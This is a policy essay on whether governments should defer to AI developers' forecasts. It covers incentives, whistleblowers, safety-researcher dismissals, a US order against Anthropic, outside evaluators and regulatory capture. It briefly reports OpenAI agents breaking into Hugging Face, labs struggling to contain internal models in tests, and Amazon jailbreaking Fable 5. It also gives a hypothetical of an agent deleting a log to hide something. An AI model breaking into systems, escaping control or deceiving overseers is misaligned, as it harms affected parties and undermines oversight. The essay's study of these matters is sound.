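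Other critics think alarm serves the companies in a different way. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the warnings "politics masked as predictions." He argues that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as automated surveillance of warehouse workers, and makes the people building AI look like humanity's indispensable guardians. He thinks this role suits them because it seems to require huge investment and very little regulation.

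Andreessen thinks the companies warn about AI to get more regulation, and O'Sullivan thinks they do it to get less. Both could be right about different companies or different rules. But if critics can explain the same warning by opposite motives, a possible motive is weak evidence of why a company gave the warning. A minister would learn more from how a company responds to a bill that would raise its own costs as well as its rivals'.

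In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). A slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead, but it could also cost them sales and investment. Samrat X and Sharma argue that these men may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also be extremely dangerous, since the two "are not mutually exclusive."

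### Careers, funding and selection

Academic researchers are often less independent of the industry than their job titles suggest. Nur Ahmed and two colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of people with new doctorates in AI took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Over roughly the same period, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% to 38%. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, although universities were still the leading source of highly cited research.

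A professor who wants to study the most advanced models may need a company's permission, computing power or money, and many of her students will want jobs there. She can depend on industry in these ways without her opinions being biased. To measure bias, researchers would need to compare the forecasts of people who are similar except in who pays them. The large surveys of AI experts were not designed to do this.

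People who warn about AI for a living have professional interests too. Nonprofits that study catastrophic risk need donors who think the risk is serious, and a researcher who decided it was negligible might have to find another job. Skeptics who built their reputations on doubt would also find it awkward to change their minds. Guerrero notes that experts want prestige and influence as well as money. These motives don't always make people less accurate, because being right can be the best way to build a reputation, but long-range forecasters can become famous decades before anyone knows whether they were right.

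Who becomes an expert can also bias expert opinion, even if no one distorts their views. People who expect AI to change the world have more reason to study it, join an AI laboratory or work on its dangers than people who expect little from it. A survey of the field will then partly measure the beliefs that led people into it. Measuring the size of this effect would require knowing what researchers believed before they chose their careers.

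Who chooses to reply can also skew a survey's results. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers are very worried about AI. If 20% of the worried researchers reply and 13% of the others do, the overall response rate is about 15%, as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. About 40% of the respondents will be very worried, even though everyone answered honestly. AI Impacts reduced this danger by not mentioning risk in its invitation. The bias could also run the other way if the most worried researchers were too busy to reply.

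### Testimony against interest

Experts are more convincing when they risk losing money or a job by speaking. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 over fears about the future of AI. Hinton said at the time that he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he said had acted responsibly. Leaving was a limited sacrifice, though, since he was 75 and already one of the most honored scientists in his field.

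Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before he had qualified for any stock. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he had worked there for four months and needed to stay for six. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

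Coxon's resignation is strong evidence against the theory that AI researchers warn of catastrophe only to raise the price of their shares, because he left just before his own shares arrived. He still had some interests, since he owned stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, and his post received over 115 million views. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, even though an accusation would have drawn more attention.

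Some people have criticized their companies without leaving. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Such an admission could embarrass Anthropic, so a minister should give it more weight than a reassurance from Hubinger.

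*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the companies had struggled to contain or control these models in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

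OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us."

These warnings are harder to weigh than Coxon's. A company earns less from a model it can't release, so employees with stock would seem to be speaking against their interests. But investors might be impressed by a model too powerful to release, and value the company more highly. The sources were also anonymous, which protected them from retaliation but meant that they risked less by speaking. Because of this anonymity, a minister can't check their records or find out how many colleagues disagree, but she could ask both companies for the test results.

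Guerrero distinguishes whether an expert believes what she says from whether it is likely to be true. If she sacrifices something to give a warning, that is good evidence that she believes it. Coxon's resignation is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, since a person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" of extinction risk, but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. He has very little reason to lie about this, but his sincerity does not make the number more precise.

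### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave few details.

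The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them. Korbak wrote separately that the company cited his communication with METR as its reason for firing him, although talking to METR was his job.

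Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can follow the reasoning behind their actions. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for this access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported the problem within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about less monitorable AI designs to the press.

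Balesni said they lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly denied such allegations and says it has not abandoned its safety commitments.

An outsider can't tell from these accounts which side is right. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to tolerate criticism, and the researchers have one in defending their reputations. The researchers' account is more detailed, and so easier to disprove if it is false, which counts somewhat in its favor. But a company that has investigated its own employees may have legitimate reasons not to publish what it found.

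The dismissals could affect what governments hear even if OpenAI was entirely justified. The researchers say that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak and no longer know what the rules allow. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's unreleased model is dangerous. She expects its staff to warn her with probability 0.8 if it is dangerous and 0.2 if it isn't. If she hears nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 10%. Now suppose that fear halves both probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.1. If she hears nothing, she should lower her estimate only to

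(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%.

A warning would still raise it to 63%. Fear of speaking makes employees' silence less reassuring, but it doesn't necessarily make their warnings less credible. Governments therefore have a reason to protect employees who speak to them, whoever was right in this dispute. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on limiting the pace of AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues.

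### Anthropic's share sale and its critics

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement accused the company of not living up to its reputation for safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the letter's central charge that Anthropic is racing to be the first to develop self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such systems or that a few might gain too much power from them. The Center led the effort, and more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, signed within a week.

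Anthropic's chief executive had signed the Center's warning about extinction in 2023. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider and bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. The split counts against the idea that safety organizations simply spread alarm on behalf of AI companies. The Center still has its own interests, since it depends on public attention and donations, and its timing coincided with intense public interest in Anthropic.

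The statement's signatories had very different interests. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, and the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, a prominent accelerationist (someone who wants AI to develop faster). Guerrero thinks that agreement among experts is better evidence when they don't all have the same incentives. Wanting a safety grant, for example, can't explain why Jezos signed. But people with different interests may also sign the same statement for different reasons. One may think that Anthropic is reckless, and another that its warnings are hypocritical and bad for the industry. The statement is also about how one company behaves, so it is very little help to a minister who wants to know when AI will transform society.

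*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics think going public will test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Going public should also change how ministers treat what Anthropic's leaders say, because shareholders are now part of the audience for every public statement, and a forecast of rapid progress can move the share price within minutes. However, US law penalizes public companies for misleading investors about important facts, which gives Anthropic a new reason to be careful when it describes what its models can do now. The law gives companies more freedom in their statements about the future, which are also the hardest for ministers to check.

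### What Guerrero would change

Guerrero thinks that people who depend on experts need help from institutions, because people's own judgment about whom to trust is unreliable and easy to exploit. He considers several remedies. Experts should disclose their interests, but this does little good when everyone already knows they all have some. Credentials show that a person has studied a subject, but not that she is sincere.

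He puts more hope in an expert's record of success and record of integrity. The successes should be ones that ordinary people can understand, such as predictions that came true. The record of integrity includes whether the expert has misrepresented opponents, refused to share data, claimed authority outside her field or kept repeating claims after others refuted them. An official could collect much of this information about a leading AI forecaster without knowing any computer science, and it would help even before the forecasts can be checked.

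Governments can also try to give experts a personal stake in being right. In one of Guerrero's examples, the officials responsible for protecting a Chinese airline's computers from the year-2000 bug had to be on a plane when 2000 began. Rewards for accurate forecasts work similarly for questions that resolve within a few years, but they can't do much for forecasts about 2050. Badly chosen rewards can make matters worse. Guerrero points out that tying executives' pay to the share price has led some to commit fraud to raise the price.

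His most ambitious proposal is a public Database of Experts, run by a neutral body, that lists each person's credentials, successes, failures and record of integrity. A parliament seeking advice would draw names at random from the qualified people in it, and might question a hundred of them to see whether they agreed. This would prevent companies and ministers from choosing only experts who were sure to say what they wanted to hear.

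AI Impacts already comes fairly close to this in its surveys by inviting every author it can reach who published at certain venues. A government could improve on these surveys by paying a smaller random sample well enough that nearly everyone replied, which would greatly reduce the bias from some people choosing not to answer. It would still need money from outside the industry and people whom all sides trusted to run the database. Random selection also can't remove a bias that a whole field shares. If most people who study AI chose the subject because they expected it to transform the world, most of a random hundred of them will expect it too.

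## The need for developers' cooperation

A government could have a reason to defer to AI developers even if it had no idea whether their forecasts were right. It needs their help to regulate AI, and they may be less willing to help officials who dismiss their forecasts.

The idea owes much to Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI power paradox* (2023). Ian Bremmer had founded a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman was then running the startup Inflection AI. They wrote that governments "neither understand nor control AI," while a handful of companies decide what models can do and who can use them. They expected any rules made without the companies to fail, and wanted companies to attend international summits and sign the agreements. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), they added that regulators could oversee AI properly only by collaborating with the companies. Fisher and Severini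 cite them when explaining why policy leaders might have a practical reason to defer. The full argument would be:

1. Effective rules for AI need information, skilled staff and compliance that only developers can supply.
2. Developers cooperate more readily with governments that take their view of the future seriously.
3. Governments should therefore defer to developers about the AI trajectory.

### What cooperation requires

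Governments need developers' cooperation because developers hold the unreleased models and the records of what went wrong in testing, employ many of the people who understand both, and run the systems that a rule would have to change. But a government can get this cooperation without believing developers' forecasts. Similarly, a bank supervisor needs a bank to share its loan records and obey her orders, but she doesn't have to accept its forecast of house prices.

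There is less evidence that developers help only governments that share their outlook. They may also cooperate because the law requires it, because they want government contracts, or because they hope the same rules will bind their rivals. The European Union regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, yet PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Developers also disagree about the future, so a government that adopted one company's forecast to please it might offend another.

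Even if deferring to developers made them more cooperative, that would be the wrong kind of reason to believe their forecasts. Suppose a company would share more data with a minister who expected AGI by 2030. She would benefit from expecting it, but that benefit isn't evidence that AGI will arrive by then, and she can't raise her estimate from 10% to 50% just because doing so would be useful. She could pretend to agree, or plan for the company's date without believing it. But if the company will share safety information only on those terms, she has a better reason to make disclosure compulsory than to change her plans.

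Bremmer and Suleyman wanted states to keep a final veto, and developers to have to show that their systems are safe rather than governments having to believe them. They also called for regulators with the skill and legal access to inspect important models directly, and said that voluntary pledges were no substitute for binding law. Bremmer has since written about companies and governments becoming too close, in an essay subtitled "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power," which he introduces in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*.

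### Voluntary access before release

The United States tried three ways of getting inside information in 2026, and none required officials to accept a forecast. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unreleased model is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

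The developer voluntarily gives the government a model to test for itself, under promises of confidentiality. The test measures what the model can do now, so the result is the same whether the official in charge expects AGI in 2028 or in 2060.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory license, and Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. But later events made the framework look less voluntary. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news," and reports that the administration cleared a broad release in July. Reddy's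 *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that within weeks the government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models. OpenAI consented, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw its models.

Outsiders cannot judge the terms, because the White House had still not published the framework a month after finalizing it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The big companies had read it, but the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump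 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

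The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export license. The department had often used this power to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used it so broadly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that a Biden-era rule would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the export-control list, but that the Trump administration had rescinded it.

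The order required Anthropic to withdraw its models, but not to disclose any information. It was prompted by information from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

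Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and its reports on misuse before publication. It also offered staff and computing power for government tests. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier work with the government, so the order may not explain all of it. Still, Anthropic made these promises to officials who had just overruled its judgment about its own product, which is evidence that a government can get a developer's help without sharing its views.

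The case also shows that Bremmer and Suleyman underestimated governments. They expected that a few businesses would largely determine the course of AI for at least several years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did. Yet in 2026 a single government letter took two leading models off the market in an evening. But most governments have no such power over an American company, so a minister in a smaller country depends much more on developers' consent.

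### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

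The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners work for the government and banks must let them in by law, whereas METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them there. A minister learns what METR's staff have found only if they publish it or Anthropic allows them to tell her.

These agreements built on earlier ones. OpenAI has supported outside tests of some unreleased models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. For a separate review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR saw five passages the company had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions,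 according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

Some of the companies' edits have been minor. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to a confidential draft from one report, and said its conclusions had not changed. Anthropic's cuts to METR's study of the company's research speed-up mattered more, because readers had to trust METR's judgment of evidence they could not see.

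METR is easier to trust than a company assessing itself. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. It still depends on companies inviting it back. A company could decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator whose reports it disliked, and an evaluator that feared this might soften its wording without being asked. Governments could reduce this pressure by giving approved evaluators a legal right of access.

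### Regulatory capture

Working closely with developers carries the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests rather than the public's. This can happen without bribery. Suppose a rule would be worth $1 billion to five companies and would cost 300 million people $1.2 billion. Each company would gain $200 million and so be willing to pay for lobbyists, while each citizen would lose $4 and probably never hear of the rule.

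In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, for which they interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. They most often described these channels of influence:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews that raised it |
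|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby for particular rules | 13 |
| Academic capture | Industry money and access affect research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials find out | 9 |
| Status | Officials are reluctant to contradict people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

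The interviews record experts' beliefs and don't measure how much influence companies actually had. But they help explain why deference is risky. A government that relies on developers for its view of the future lets them set much of its agenda, even if no one lobbies.

Companies have also spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 a group that included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. Companies that disagree about regulation are less likely to capture a regulator together, but the public may not want either side's policies.

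The June executive order shows how hard it is to tell influence from capture. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order gave it 30. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbyist Sean Cooksey called this a minor win for the technology industry, but thought the industry had lost on most other points, since the government still decides which models the framework covers. The shorter window counts as capture only if the public needed the other 60 days, for example because testers would have found dangers they now miss. Outsiders can't judge that while the tests remain classified.

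Cooksey was counsel to Vice President JD Vance before joining BGR. Anthropic has hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer. In 2025 he was one of three leaders of the expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI, and state lawmakers drew on its report for the law they passed that year. Officials who might want such a job later have a reason not to antagonize the industry, though neither move shows that anyone did a company a favor. A government can weaken that reason by requiring a waiting period before officials take such jobs.

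A government can also use regulation for its own purposes. The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says in return for permission to release it. The free-market James Madison Institute also warns that future administrations would use control over releases as a political tool. A company that depends on officials' goodwill might then adjust its public forecasts to suit them, and a minister who deferred to those forecasts would be hearing her own government's views.

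### The cost of keeping a distance

If officials kept away from the industry to avoid capture, their rules would probably be worse. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that regulators in most complex fields lack the expertise and resources to manage alone, and that AI makes both shortages worse. They think rules usually work better when regulators draw on the knowledge of companies and other groups.

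The order against Anthropic supports them. Anyone who ran the service could have told the Commerce Department that a ban on foreign users would also cut off Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the decision as arbitrary because it was based on neither a formal testing process nor an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Officials could have avoided some of these mistakes by consulting Anthropic, even if they rejected all its views about the future.

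They would still have had to be careful about what they adopted from it. After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Governments need a scale like this, and few people outside the companies could write one.

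But the first criterion also suits the companies. A jailbreak scores low if other widely available models can do the same thing, so as all models become better at hacking, the same dangerous behavior will score lower. A regulator can use the companies' technical knowledge and still set the baseline for comparison herself, for example by measuring every jailbreak against the tools available in a fixed year.

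### Designs that separate cooperation from deference

Government testing institutes let officials examine developers' models without relying on developers' opinions of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and other leading laboratories have since joined them, according to the James Madison Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The developer supplies the model and answers questions, but the institute's staff decide what the results mean.

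These institutes mostly depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, and they may come to depend on companies for equipment too. If CAISI ran its tests on computing power that Anthropic had donated, for example, it would have to go to the company it was testing whenever it needed more. A government can avoid this by paying for its own computing power. Ministers also have to use the institute they have. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet it acted on Amazon's report.

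A legal duty to disclose works even when a company would rather not cooperate. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

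The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply, with deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act binds it anyway. However, Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act explicitly defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which are finished products, and not for the models inside them. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the developer had to report an event.

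The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost business. If it thought only about money, a single $1 million penalty would not persuade it to report, even if it were certain to be caught. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which for a company with revenue of $30 billion is $900 million. That company should report if it thinks the chance of receiving the maximum fine for silence is above

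50 / 900 ≈ 5.6%.

Companies also fear for their reputations, so California's penalty may work better than this suggests. But neither law requires officials to accept a company's interpretation of what it reports.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a further safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators and companies often do best by cooperating, but that the long relationships that make cooperation possible also make capture easier. They therefore wanted to give public-interest groups access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take violators to court. If one group grew too friendly with the industry, others could compete to replace it.

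US water pollution law already does part of this. Factories have to file regular public reports on what they discharge, and citizens can sue a factory that breaks its limits if the government fails to act. Environmental groups have won many cases using the polluters' own figures.

AI regulators could not publish everything in the same way, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power grid would help attackers. They could instead give security clearances to a few people from public-interest groups and let them see the test results and attend meetings with developers. They could also publish the framework's procedures without revealing test questions. The Protect Democracy Project is still trying to obtain documents about rules that the largest developers have already read.

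## Values and democratic authority

Even if developers cooperate fully and a government has an accurate forecast of how AI will develop, ministers still have to decide which risks are worth taking and who should bear them. They can't work this out from the forecast alone.

### From a forecast to a rule

In a hypothetical case, a health minister and a security minister must decide whether companies may openly release AI models that can help design viruses. Both accept a forecast that, over ten years, open release would save 20,000 lives through faster medical research but carry a 1% chance that someone uses a released model to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The epidemic risk amounts to an average of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths, so open release would save a net 10,000 lives on average.

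The health minister would allow it, because she thinks a government should save as many lives as it can expect to. The security minister would forbid it, because he thinks a government should not expose people to a risk of mass death they never agreed to, even for a larger average benefit. He also cares who gains and who loses. Most of the patients who benefit would live in countries with good hospitals, and the epidemic would do the most damage where hospitals are poor. Both ministers understand the forecast and could defend their rules to a critic.

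A different forecast might end their dispute. If the chance of an epidemic were one in a million, the security minister might well accept open release. If it were 10%, the expected death toll would be 100,000 and the health minister would forbid open release too. Between these extremes, the ministers could agree on every fact and still want different rules.

Governments faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) points out that epidemiologists know much more than most citizens about how to slow a virus, but have no exclusive knowledge of how to weigh personal freedom against illness and death. An AI researcher who recommends a pause in development is in a similar position. She may know better than a minister how likely a disaster is, but she doesn't know any better than the minister how many delayed cures people should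 accept to avoid it.

### Inductive risk

It would be convenient if experts supplied the facts and officials then added the values. But many philosophers of science think experts already make value judgments when they decide what to report. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues roughly as follows:

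1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their work.

For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that detonating the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He thought it would be interesting to know whether they had consciously asked themselves this question.

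The philosopher Heather Douglas has developed the argument since 2000. According to *Inductive Risk*, she holds that scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of possible errors when they decide how much proof to require. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* adds that scientists already weigh errors when they formulate the evidence. Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI agent deleted a log file, and can't tell whether it made a mistake or was hiding something. Counting doubtful cases like this as deception will raise more false alarms but miss less real deception. A forecaster who later reads that the agent deceived its users in 4% of tests is relying on how she classified those cases.

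Suppose a parliamentary committee asks a scientist whether AGI is near, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it will arrive within five years. If she faced 100 questions where she put the chance at 30%, and her probabilities were accurate, always saying yes would raise about 70 false alarms, while always saying no would leave parliament without about 30 warnings it needed. After a false alarm, parliament may waste billions, hold back useful products and ignore the next warning. Without a warning, it may have no plan when AI starts to replace workers or help criminals. Her evidence supports the 30% estimate, but to answer yes or no she also has to judge which mistakes would be worse.

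Two scientists who both see a 30% chance of AGI by a given date might give a legislative committee opposite answers about whether AGI is "near" because one worries more about false alarms. The committee would probably think they disagreed about AI. A legislator who deferred to either scientist would also adopt that scientist's values, probably without knowing it.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that we need value judgments to decide how to act, but not to decide what to believe. Even if he was right, testifying to a parliament is an action, so the scientist still has to consider the possible consequences of her answer.

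### Reporting a probability instead

The scientist could avoid the yes-or-no question by telling the committee that the probability is 30%. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) defends this approach in general. He accepts that deciding whether a hypothesis is probable enough to act on requires value judgments, but concludes that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do.

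Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor vaccinating a child should insist on a higher probability that the batch is safe than a vet vaccinating a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, that verdict may be wrong for one of them. If she tells them both the probability that it is safe, each can make the right decision. A forecast of AGI has even more uses. A security agency may want to prepare if the chance is 30%, while an education ministry may not want to rewrite the school curriculum unless it is at least 80%.

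Rudner had anticipated this defense. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This makes sense if "30%" expresses how confident the scientist is, rather than a further claim she has established. But Jeffrey admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He also admitted that his view doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without probabilities.

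His proposal doesn't remove the value judgments that scientists make when they estimate a probability. They have to choose a definition of AGI and decide which data to trust. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, two ways of asking about high-level machine intelligence gave dates 17 years apart, and a scientist who mainly feared warning too late would have had a reason to emphasize the earlier date. Scientists also have to decide whether to mention a danger they consider only 1% likely when nobody has asked about it.

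According to Dressel, many specialists now reject value-free science as impossible or as a bad ideal. Even so, legislators have good reason to prefer Jeffrey's kind of advice. If they hear only that AGI is near, they cannot separate the scientist's evidence from her attitude to false alarms. They can apply their own values to most of the decision if she instead tells them "30%," how she defines AGI, and what figures other reasonable methods would have given. This also fits Rudner's own view of objectivity, since he wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make and the ones they might have made instead.

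Officials don't always have time to get a probability from experts and then decide for themselves. If an AI system is breaking into hospitals' computers, they may need an engineer to tell them whether to shut it down. A parliament can still set the values in advance by instructing its advisers how cautious to be. For example, it could tell them to accept several unnecessary shutdowns for each real attack they prevent.

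### Christiano's division of labor

If experts cannot keep values out of their work entirely, citizens need some way to stay in control of policies that depend on it. Christiano (2012), in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, proposes that citizens choose society's aims and experts advise on how to achieve them. By aims he means basic values, limits on what the state may do, and trade-offs between values. His argument has four main steps:

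1. Citizens should have equal power over aims, because they disagree about them and society has no public standard for identifying moral experts.
2. Good policy requires specialized knowledge that most citizens have no time to acquire.
3. Scientific theories reflect the interests of particular groups less than choices of aims do, so citizens have less need to vote on them.
4. Citizens can therefore remain in control if they choose the aims and everyone else in the political system faithfully pursues them.

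On this view, policymakers may defer to experts about forecasts. Christiano compares the expert community to a filter that removes theories without substantial expert support. A politician may then act on any theory that remains, even if she can't explain why it is better than its rivals. A minister could plan for AGI in the 2030s or for several decades of gradual change, since serious experts defend both. However, Christiano thinks a layperson is justified in siding with a majority of experts only if it includes nearly all of them.

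Christiano doesn't allow experts to choose the aims of policy. A citizen may still ask a philosopher whether faster medical progress is worth a risk of disaster, and be convinced by the answer. But the state must not give philosophers or AI researchers extra votes on the question, because that would publicly favor their interests over everyone else's.

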